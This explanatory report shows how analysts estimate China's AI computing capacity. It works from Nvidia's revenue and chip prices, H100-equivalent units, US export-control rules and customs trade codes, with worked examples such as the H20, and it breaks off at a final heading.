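# Using commercial chip sales data to estimate a rival's AI computing capacity

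## What is counted when a rival's AI computing power is estimated

Estimating a rival's AI computing capacity means working out how much hardware another country has for training and running artificial intelligence. A state cannot inspect a rival's data centres and count the machines, so analysts infer the number from chip sellers' financial accounts, customs declarations, suppliers' production figures, market research and press reports. Nearly all the public work concerns China, whose purchases of advanced chips the United States has restricted since October 2022.

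An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models in a data centre. Many AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images on a screen. The American firm Nvidia sells the best-known ones, including the H100. Google designs its own line, the TPU, and the Chinese firm Huawei sells the Ascend line.

These chips supply the computing power, or "compute", that a model needs for training, when it learns from large amounts of data, and for inference, when the finished model answers its users. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years. The computing speed that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers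 made up the difference mostly by spending more and connecting more chips together, which is why growth in AI shows up in chip sales.

Developers kept buying chips because more compute kept producing better models. Studies of "scaling laws" found that a basic measure of a model's error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase, though skill at any particular task can improve in jumps. Inference, which means running a trained model, matters as much to a state as training does. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but a service with many users needs thousands, and Nvidia has estimated that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A country short of chips might still train a strong model but lack the hardware to deploy it widely.

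### Why hardware can be counted

The idea of estimating a state's AI strength from its hardware comes mostly from Sastry and colleagues, who compared compute with the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and nobody has a good measure of talent. But "chips can be counted," as they put it. A chip is a physical object with a published speed, and only one user can use it at a time.

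Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it needs a building, a power connection and usually a permit. Satellite images can reveal such a site but not what its chips are computing, and an owner could hide the site underground or inside another industrial plant.

Counting chips when they are sold avoids having to find the buildings that house them, and it works because so few firms control key stages of the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines TSMC depended on, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. The field of chip designers has since widened a little. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that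 tracks AI, covers five of them (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products and has disclosed shipments of some chip generations.

Sastry and colleagues proposed using public information about states' hardware to estimate their AI capabilities. They called open-source evidence a coarse method for identifying leading developers, and they warned that the compute used to train a model is only a rough proxy for what the model can do. A chip count puts a loose limit on what a rival could build and run, and better algorithms can raise that limit without any new chips.

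### A common unit

Compute capacity is the total rated arithmetic speed of a set of AI chips, whether or not they are in use. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its rated speed by that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It compares the chips' speeds at dense 8-bit arithmetic. "8-bit" means each number takes up eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. "Dense" means the chip doesn't skip multiplications by zero.

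American export rules use a different measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The 2022 rules already multiplied speed by bit length, but according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the 2023 revision replaced that product with the more closely defined TPP. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the product is calculated from the chip's dense speed at each bit length it supports, and the highest result is the chip's TPP.

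The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP per H100. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, so an H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 16 bits the chip runs about half as fast, which gives the same TPP.

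Now take a weaker chip, one that sits exactly on 4,800 TPP, the performance threshold in the American rules of 2022:

- 4,800 ÷ 8 = 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second
- 600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.3 H100e

Ten thousand of these chips count as 3,000 H100e. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

The choice of unit hardly matters for most chips, since speed usually doubles when the bit length halves, but it does matter for a chip that breaks this pattern. For example, a hypothetical chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits has a TPP of 6,400, or 0.4 of an H100's, but counts as only 0.2 H100e when measured by 8-bit speed.

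A more serious weakness is that both units count only arithmetic speed. A chip also needs fast memory and fast links to its neighbours. The American rules of 2022 restricted chips partly by the speed of those links, and Nvidia responded by making versions for China with links slow enough to fall below the limit. In H100e, a chip with slow links counts for as much as one with fast links and the same arithmetic speed. The newer H200 has roughly the same TPP as an H100 but faster memory, which H100e does not reflect. American regulators no longer rely on arithmetic speed alone. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets separate ceilings for TPP and memory bandwidth. A total in H100e is best read as the chips' combined rated arithmetic speed, which may differ from their performance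 in use.

A chip count depends on what is treated as one chip. A finished chip may contain several dies, the separate pieces of silicon that a factory cuts from a wafer. An analyst who starts from wafers counts dies, while one who starts from sales counts finished products and may get half the number for the same hardware. CSET notes that the export rules add up the TPP of everything on a circuit board.

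### Four quantities behind one phrase

"China's AI compute" can stand for any of four numbers, and a good deal of apparent disagreement between estimates comes from mixing them up.

The most direct estimate from sales data is the number of chips sold in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Epoch AI tries to count chips at delivery, but they may then take time to install, so they are counted somewhat before they add to working capacity.

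Adding up past sales and subtracting worn-out chips gives the installed stock, meaning all chips acquired and still working. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from early 2026, put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100e, without subtracting worn-out chips. This omission has little effect on a world total, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments exceed all earlier shipments combined. It matters more for a country under export controls. When the controls tightened in 2023, CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on stockpiles of chips they had already imported, and worn-out chips matter more to the estimate as a stock ages.

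According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about a quarter. The Chinese share covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that customers in mainland China bought. It excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Because of that last exclusion, ownership is a different measure from the computing power a country's firms use, wherever the chips are located. The two also differ outside China. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, so a ranking by ownership would place both near the bottom.

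A rental in Malaysia shows how much the four numbers can differ. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. Suppose a similar Singapore company buys 10,000 H100s in one quarter, installs them in Malaysia and rents them all to a developer in Beijing.

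| Quantity | Where the 10,000 H100s appear |
|---|---|
| Chips sold in the period | In Nvidia's sales for that quarter, to a customer outside China |
| Installed stock | In the world's stock and Malaysia's, not in China's |
| Chips owned by a country's firms | Under Singapore; China's figure does not move |
| Computing used by a country's firms | Under China, for as long as the rental lasts |

The chips belong in a different row if the Beijing developer's own Malaysian subsidiary buys them, because they are then Chinese-owned even though they never enter China. American law treats that purchase much like a sale to the parent. Under May 2026 guidance summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the licence requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered. Quartz (2026) relayed reports that Chinese firms may nonetheless have acquired advanced Nvidia chips through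 such subsidiaries without licences. A count limited to customers in mainland China would miss those chips too.

The right measure depends on what the analyst wants to know. Computing used is the right measure of what Chinese developers can train this year, and an ownership figure will be too low because it leaves out rented chips. An estimate of what China could rely on in a conflict should discount rented chips heavily, because whoever holds them can cut off the customer. Hardware on Chinese soil is the safer measure in that case.

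### Four ways to get compute

A country's firms can buy foreign chips legally, smuggle them in, use them remotely, or buy chips made at home. The seller's records contain different information about each channel.

Legal purchases leave the fullest record. The seller books the revenue, customs officers log the shipment, and if the chip needs a licence, BIS has a file on it. An outsider who has the seller's accounts and knows roughly what each chip cost can make a reasonable estimate of how many were sold.

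Sales of domestically produced chips are also recorded, but by the rival's own companies, so the chips don't appear in any American firm's accounts. This gap has grown. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within the past year as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

Sales records count smuggled chips correctly in the total but list the wrong destination. The manufacturer sells the chips to a buyer in a permitted country and books the revenue, and then someone diverts them.

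Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them. The manufacturer's sales records identify the owner of the data centre but not the remote users. For years export paperwork did not identify these users either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, which put the service outside the export rules. Remote access was already in heavy use by January 2025, when the chip analyst Dylan Patel, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

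Of the four ways China gets chips, only legal purchase leaves a foreign seller's record with both the correct number and the correct country. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips are already in the world total, but under the wrong country or the wrong user. An analyst who adds them to China's total has to subtract them from someone else's to avoid counting them twice. Chips made in China don't appear in foreign sellers' accounts, so the analyst has to count them using other data.

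### The American controls, by date

US policy has changed the relative size of these channels several times, so an estimate makes sense only in light of the rules in force when the chips were acquired.

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed and added one of performance per unit of chip area, which brought in chips that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rule.
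- April 2025: the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China, and Nvidia's official exports there paused.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, and BIS began case-by-case review of licences on 15 January 2026.
- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access took effect, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), with a licence requirement for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

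## From a seller's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but seldom the number of chips it sold. An outsider who wants that number has to work back from the money, even for chips that China bought legally. The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation estimates Nvidia's sales from 2022 onwards. For each chip model in each quarter, the calculation has two steps:

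- units = revenue × share ÷ price
- capacity = units × relative speed

Revenue is what Nvidia earned from AI computing products in the quarter, and the share is the fraction of that revenue that came from one chip model. The price is the average amount Nvidia received for each of those chips. Relative speed is measured against an H100, so capacity is expressed in H100e. Nvidia publishes the revenue and the speeds, but analysts have to estimate the share and the price, and most of the error comes from those estimates.

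### Revenue and its division among chips

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, gives data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion. Of that, $162.4 billion came from compute products and the rest from networking equipment, the cables and switches that connect chips. Epoch AI uses only the compute figure, because dividing the whole data-centre figure by a chip price would overstate the number of chips by about a fifth. The compute figure still includes some software and cloud services, about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 per cent of it.

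The next step is to divide the compute revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't consistently report this split, but its managers give hints when they discuss results with investors. The two most important generations here are Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and its successor Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue, and at nearly 70 per cent of compute revenue in the following quarter. Epoch AI bases its estimates of each chip's share on remarks like these and makes simplifying assumptions where there are none. For instance, it counts H200s together with H100s and sets sales of a lesser chip, the L40, to zero.

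Dividing revenue wrongly among chip generations can leave the estimated number of chips almost right but the estimated capacity badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a revision to its estimates for Google's TPUs in January 2026. After consulting experts, Epoch AI assumed that Google had moved to newer generations faster than previously thought, and it lowered its estimate of the supplier's profit margin. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5 per cent, but their estimated capacity rose by 36 per cent.

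The AI chip sales of AMD, a smaller American rival of Nvidia, are harder to estimate because AMD reports a single data-centre revenue figure that combines AI chips with ordinary server processors. That figure was $3.24 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that AI chips made up between 25 and 40 per cent of it. The high estimate is 1.6 times the low one, even before accounting for uncertainty about prices. A few sellers publish unit counts, as the Chinese chip designer Cambricon does in its annual report.

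Nvidia's newest products will need the same treatment. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Nearly $20 billion of its revenue came from Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That gives outsiders a good idea of the platform's share of revenue in its first quarter of production shipments, but they will have little price history with which to convert that revenue into a number of chips.

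### What Nvidia receives for a chip

The price in the formula is Nvidia's compute revenue per chip, which can be very different from what the final buyer paid. Resellers add their own margin, which doesn't appear in Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI found "street" prices of $35,000 to $69,000 for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, but used a range of $25,000 to $35,000. A billion dollars of revenue corresponds to about 14,500 chips at $69,000 each and about 33,000 at $30,000.

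Server sales have the opposite effect, because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete machines and the revenue from those sales also pays for other parts. One cost breakdown put an eight-chip H100 server at about 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone. But other companies assemble most servers, and a 2023 estimate attributed only about 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to H100 servers that Nvidia had packaged itself. Epoch AI sets its price ranges wide enough to cover the difference rather than trying to correct for it exactly.

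Those ranges are based on press reports, analysts' estimates and a few remarks by Nvidia. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally estimated the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. That September, the *Financial Times* quoted an estimate of $20,000 to $23,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, after recent price cuts. Epoch AI settled on $25,000 to $32,000 for Hopper chips sold in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for those sold in 2025.

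Blackwell prices are less certain, because Nvidia's customers mostly buy the chips in racks of 72 that include networking equipment, which Nvidia records as separate revenue. Estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million per rack work out to $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but the networking portion has to be subtracted. Epoch AI's resulting range for the most common B200 systems is $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range.

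### The H20 as a worked example

Nvidia's China-only H20 is a good example because the company once reported the chip's revenue separately, so there is no need to estimate its share of total revenue. Nvidia (2025) put H20 sales at $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip for that year.

- At $13,000 each: $4.6 billion ÷ $13,000 = about 354,000 chips
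- At $10,000 each: $4.6 billion ÷ $10,000 = 460,000 chips

The model uses the geometric mean of the two prices (the square root of their product) as its central figure. This is about $11,400, which gives about 403,000 chips.

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against about 16,000 for an H100, so one H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e.

- Low: 354,000 × 0.15 = about 53,000 H100e
- Central: 403,000 × 0.15 = about 60,000 H100e
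- High: 460,000 × 0.15 = 69,000 H100e

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge in that quarter for excess stock and existing purchase commitments, after the US government told it on 9 April that H20 exports to China now needed a licence. The charge is similar to the sales figure, but it adds no chips to the count because it does not represent sales to customers.

The licence requirement also shows a small weakness in how Epoch AI dates sales. Nvidia's quarters end in late January, April, July and October, and Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales. That assumption places about 30 per cent of the H20s in this example, or 120,000 chips, in April, although Nvidia learned of the new requirement nine days into the month. This kind of error moves chips between quarters but doesn't change the total.

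ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s between February 2024 and April 2025, the whole period in which China could buy the chip. Epoch AI leaves its figures unrounded only so that they add up more accurately, so the last few digits are not meaningful. At roughly $12,000 each, 1.5 million H20s cost about $18 billion, and they amount to only about 220,000 H100e.

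The same $18 billion would have bought 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each. An H20 cost nearly half as much as an H100 but had 15 per cent of its rated speed, so a dollar spent on H20s bought less than a third as much computing capacity. An analyst who knew only how much China had spent, and assumed the money went on H100s, would have overestimated the capacity it bought more than threefold.

Chinese customers had a reason to pay that much for the H20. Its memory is very fast relative to its arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. The total of 220,000 H100e is therefore a fair guide to what the H20s add to China's training capacity, but it probably understates what they add to China's capacity to serve users. Epoch AI has since begun to address this weakness in the H100e unit. Its *AI chips* page lists an index of inference performance, introduced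 in November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Reuters provides a rough check on the number of H20s. In February 2025 it reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia had shipped about a million in 2024, for over $12 billion. Adding the roughly 400,000 from the spring of 2025 gives 1.4 million, close to the 1.5 million in Epoch AI's data. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI took its H20 prices partly from Reuters.

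### Carrying the uncertainty through

In the H20 example, only the price was uncertain, so two divisions gave the whole range. More often, the chip's share of revenue is uncertain too. Suppose Nvidia had never published the $4.6 billion figure, and an analyst knew only that compute revenue was about $35 billion and that the H20's share was probably between 11 and 15 per cent. The lowest share combined with the highest price gives 296,000 chips, and the highest share with the lowest price gives 525,000. Neither result is likely, because the estimates of share and price would both have to be far off.

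Analysts deal with this by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer program picks a share and a price at random from their likely ranges, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many thousands of times. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 rounds for one of its estimates. The middle result is the median, and leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of results gives the 90% interval. If the two ranges above are themselves 90% intervals and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the number of chips is about 322,000 to 483,000.

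The program also needs a probability distribution for prices within the range. For Nvidia, it draws prices from a log-normal distribution, according to the Epoch AI changelog. This makes a central price as likely to be 1.2 times too high as 1.2 times too low, which suits prices better than a fixed number of dollars either way. Most of Epoch AI's published 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the median to one and a half times it.

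The accuracy of such an interval depends on the ranges that went into it and on whether errors in different quarters are related. If the program draws a new price for each quarter, high and low draws partly cancel out, and a 30 per cent uncertainty in each of four equal quarters shrinks to about 15 per cent for the year. But if the analyst relied on the same mistaken source all year, the error repeats every quarter and the uncertainty for the year stays at 30 per cent. This could happen with AI chips, since SemiAnalysis supplied several of the price estimates behind both the H100 and the Blackwell ranges.

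### The test against Nvidia's own count

Nvidia has given outsiders one good opportunity to check the method. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI compared his figures with its own. The last two rows of this table give the totals for both generations, first in chips and then in H100e, counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e.

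| Outside China, to October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, as chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

These errors are small for an estimate from public information. The model overcounts Hoppers and undercounts Blackwells, so the errors partly cancel in the total number of chips. They cancel less in H100e because a Blackwell is much faster than a Hopper.

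Huang gave the Blackwell figure as six million, but he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. Epoch AI worked this out from a small-print note on his slide that Blackwell has two GPUs per chip. An analyst who missed the note would have overcounted by three million chips, or 7.5 million H100e.

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell one, since 2.54 million chips contain about five million dies, and a chief executive who rounds his sales figures is more likely to round down than up. The model may also assign too much revenue to Hopper. But moving the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hoppers, some $8 billion, to Blackwell would add only about 200,000 Blackwells and close less than half the gap. The assumed Blackwell price may also be too high. For price alone to explain the whole gap, the average would have to fall from about $39,000 to $33,000,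 the bottom of the range for the cheaper of the two main versions. A combination of the two errors seems more likely, perhaps with more sales of the cheaper standalone chips than the model assumes.

The Hopper result is also less independent than it appears, because Nvidia's disclosure helped to set the price Epoch AI used. Huang said that the four million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The model allocates about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which at $25,000 each would mean five million chips. A price nearer $30,000 brings the count down to 4.2 million. In January 2026, according to its changelog, Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The corrected Hopper count was above Nvidia's, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which returned the total almost to its earlier level. Epoch AI describes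 no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15 per cent miss there is the better guide to how far the method can be wrong.

Estimates can be much less accurate when the seller discloses less. According to its changelog, Epoch AI had estimated sales of Amazon's Trainium2 chip at about 2.5 million from what it knew of the company's data centres. In March 2026 it switched to figures Amazon had disclosed, and the estimate fell to about 1.4 million.

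Huang left China out of both counts, which is the main limit of the Nvidia test for anyone interested in China. The test supports the general method, but nobody outside Nvidia has been able to check the numbers of A800s, H800s and H20s in the same way.

### Which chips went to China

Nvidia made those three models only for China, so an analyst who can estimate how many it sold also knows where the buyers were. The A800 and H800 were on sale for about a year, until the October 2023 rules restricted them. ChinaTalk, again using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. An A800 counts as about 0.3 H100e and an H800 as 1, because the H100e measure does not adjust for their slower links.

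Nvidia sold the older A100 all over the world, and Chinese customers could buy it freely from its release in 2020 until October 2022. The total number of A100s is no harder to estimate than the number of H800s, but the analyst must then estimate what fraction went to China. If Nvidia sold a million A100s, a Chinese share of 15 per cent would mean 150,000 chips and a share of 25 per cent would mean 250,000. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s, or 62,000 H100e, and warns that its confidence is lowest for these older global models. The A100s account for most of the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure for legal purchases, although they make up a small part of the capacity.

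The same difficulty arises whenever analysts want to know who owns a chip that Nvidia sells everywhere. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners starts from analysts' estimates of how much of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from each of the largest cloud companies. It checks these against the companies' reported spending on equipment, then divides the chips in proportion to revenue, with a small adjustment because the biggest customers pay less per chip. This works reasonably well for a few very large buyers that publish their spending, but less well for a country whose purchases pass through many smaller firms and resellers.

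China-only chips stopped providing new information in 2025. Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to China were essentially nil in the quarter to October of that year, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Mint reports that a year later the company was still leaving data-centre compute revenue from China out of its forecasts. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which Nvidia sells worldwide. As with the A100, outsiders would need a separate revenue figure for China or the government's licence records to count any legal sales there.

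### Billing, shipping and headquarters

Nvidia's revenue figures by country may not show how much it sells to China, because a sale's billing address, its shipping address and the customer's headquarters can all be in different places. Until 2025 Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing location. On that basis, Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18.1 per cent of the total, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes data charts. Yet shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent of revenue. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore for centralised invoicing.

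So more than $21 billion of goods were recorded under Singapore but went somewhere else, which makes the Singapore figure almost useless for estimating how many chips are there. The gap doesn't show that anyone broke the law, since a multinational company can have good reasons to handle its invoices in one office.

In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia switched to sorting revenue by where the customer is headquartered and recalculated earlier years to match. The table compares the old and new figures for the year that ended in January 2025, in billions of dollars.

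| | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other countries | 7.9 | 4.4 |

When Nvidia's revenue is counted by where customers are based instead of where they are billed, Singapore is included in the $4.4 billion for other countries, so at least $19 billion of the revenue billed there came from companies based elsewhere. The new basis also raises China's figure for the same year from $17.1 billion to about $25 billion. Mixing the two series therefore gives the wrong trend. Revenue from customers based in China was $19.7 billion the following year, a fall of 21 per cent on the new basis, but comparing it with the old $17.1 billion would suggest a rise of 15 per cent.

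An analyst also can't divide the $19.7 billion by a chip price, because it covers everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for games. That year, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the first quarter and almost no data-centre chip sales to China in the third. Some of the rest may be AI chips that Chinese companies bought for use abroad. The table doesn't show how much because, as Nvidia warns, a customer's headquarters may be in a different place from both the end customer and the shipping address.

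That difference can be large, as it is for Taiwan. Customers based there accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, but Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of the data-centre part was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Many direct customers are manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them on. The remaining 24 per cent comes to as much as $10 billion, and the accounts don't list those end customers' countries. Suppose that a Taiwanese manufacturer has Nvidia bill its Singapore office, builds the chips into servers in Taiwan, and sells the servers to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia would once have listed the sale under Singapore and would now list it under Taiwan, but neither method would list it under China.

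## What customs records show and what they miss

Customs records show where goods go, regardless of who pays for them. When the Taiwanese manufacturer in the last example ships its servers to Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and Malaysia records an import from Taiwan, even though Nvidia sent its bill to Singapore. Both records show the correct country for the hardware, but not that a Chinese company owns the data centre.

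Each record begins with a declaration in which an importer, or its broker, tells customs the type of goods, their value, their quantity or weight, the country that made them and the country that sent them. The exporter files a similar form that names the destination. Both forms identify the goods by a code from the Harmonized System (HS), a classification that nearly every country uses. The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere, and countries can add more, as the United States does with its ten-digit codes.

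Statistics offices add up customs declarations by product code, partner country and month. The published totals leave out firm names and chip models.

### No code for AI chips

The Harmonized System has no code that covers only AI chips. The same chip can change code on its way to a data centre, because customs treats a bare chip as a component, a chip on a circuit board as a computer part, and a server as a computer.

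| HS code | How an AI chip may travel under it | What else travels under it |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31, processors and controllers | As a bare chip | Processors for phones, cars and laptops |
| 8473.30, computer parts and accessories | On a circuit board | Ordinary motherboards and other parts |
| 8471.80, other computer units | On an add-in card | Ordinary graphics cards |
| 8471.50, processing units | Inside a server | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |

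The American government ran into this problem in January 2026, when it put a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists the last three codes in the table as the codes affected by the tariff. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the tariff applies only to "certain advanced semiconductor imports", so an importer also has to know which chip a shipment contains, a detail that published statistics don't include.

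Analysts therefore choose which codes to count, and their totals depend heavily on the choice. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses 8542.31 for chips and 8471.80 for servers. It puts world imports in 2023 at $304 billion for chips and $35 billion for servers, but the server figure leaves out everything under 8471.50. For *Trade in AI-Related Products*, the economist Michael Waugh used a language model to pick out the ten-digit US codes for goods that go into building and running AI infrastructure, and found that these goods made up 23 per cent of all US imports in 2025. His selection is useful for studying the AI boom's effect on trade, but it is far too broad for counting chips.

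The Federal Reserve (2026) has published a monthly series of global AI-related imports that starts in January 2022. The series fell by 17 per cent from January to February 2022. February is a short month, and that year the Lunar New Year holiday closed many Asian factories for its first week, so the drop is weak evidence about demand for AI chips. A global total also can't show which country the chips went to.

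Value per kilogram can help separate AI servers from ordinary computers. Suppose an AI server is worth $290,000 and weighs 130 kilograms, while a laptop is worth $900 and weighs 2 kilograms. The server is worth about $2,200 per kilogram and the laptop $450. If the average for a month's shipments rises from $500 to $2,000 per kilogram, the mix has probably shifted towards AI servers. Unit counts are less useful because one "unit" may be a laptop, a server with eight AI chips or a rack with 72.

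### Chips that arrive inside other goods

Analysts who look only at chip imports can badly underestimate how many chips a country acquires, as American trade figures show. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that the United States has a roughly balanced chip trade with Taiwan, even though it depends on Taiwan for its most advanced processors. American companies and consumers use roughly a quarter of the world's chips, and American factories make about 10 per cent. Yet the country reports only about $40 billion of chip imports, or 3 per cent of the world total.

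Customs officers classify the product that crosses the border, so they count a chip in a server as part of a computer. US production and reported chip imports together come to 13 per cent of the world's chips, about half of what the country uses. The American Enterprise Institute concludes that about 10 per cent of the world's chips enter the United States inside phones, computers and other goods.

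The sum is rough because it adds a share of world production to a share of world imports. Many chips cross several borders before they reach a user, and each crossing adds to world imports, so the $40 billion may be more than 3 per cent of the chips made. That would make the hidden part smaller. The sum also ignores American chip exports, and subtracting them would make the hidden part larger. Neither correction seems likely to remove a gap this large.

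AI servers make the problem worse because customs records classify them as computers, even though they contain very expensive chips. Tom's Hardware's *US trade deficit hits a record $1.2 trillion* reports that American imports of computer hardware and semiconductors together exceeded $450 billion in 2025, more than ten times the $40 billion for chips alone. The two figures cover different years and the larger one includes many ordinary computers, but an analyst looking for AI chips would have to examine computer imports too.

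Chip import figures overstate China's AI capacity because its factories import huge numbers of chips and send many of them abroad again inside phones and laptops. OEC puts mainland China's 2023 imports under 8542.31 at $52.5 billion and those of the United States at only $14.8 billion, even though the United States was receiving most of the world's new AI chips.

### From dollars to computing capacity

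After finding the right goods, an analyst has to convert their value into a number of chips. Taiwan's trade with Malaysia is an example. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. These figures cover customs heading 8471, which includes both laptops and AI servers. The 550-fold rise in two years was too fast for laptop sales to explain, so AI servers probably account for most of it.

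The number of chips depends on the type of server. At the prices discussed in the previous section, an H100 might cost $26,000 alone and about $36,000 with its share of the server's cost. A Blackwell chip in a rack might cost $42,000, including networking, and counts as 2.5 H100e.

- If all the goods were H100 servers: $1.87 billion ÷ $36,000 = about 52,000 chips, or 52,000 H100e
- If all were Blackwell racks: $1.87 billion ÷ $42,000 = about 45,000 chips, or 110,000 H100e

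The same customs figure could therefore represent twice as much capacity under the second assumption. The cost of an H100e falls by more than half between the two generations, so an analyst who kept using the old price would undercount capacity. Other price changes lead to an overcount. If memory becomes more expensive, as it did during the AI boom, a server's customs value rises but its rated speed doesn't.

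Even the value can be in doubt. *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), from the market research firm TrendForce, gives $2.4 billion for the same exports in the same month and cites the same Taiwanese trade agency. That would mean 67,000 H100s instead of 52,000. The two reports may have used different sets of codes, or Taiwan may have revised its figures. Customs data also can't confirm that the GPUs were Nvidia's, as the headline states, because HS codes don't identify the manufacturer.

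### The AI Chip Imports explorer

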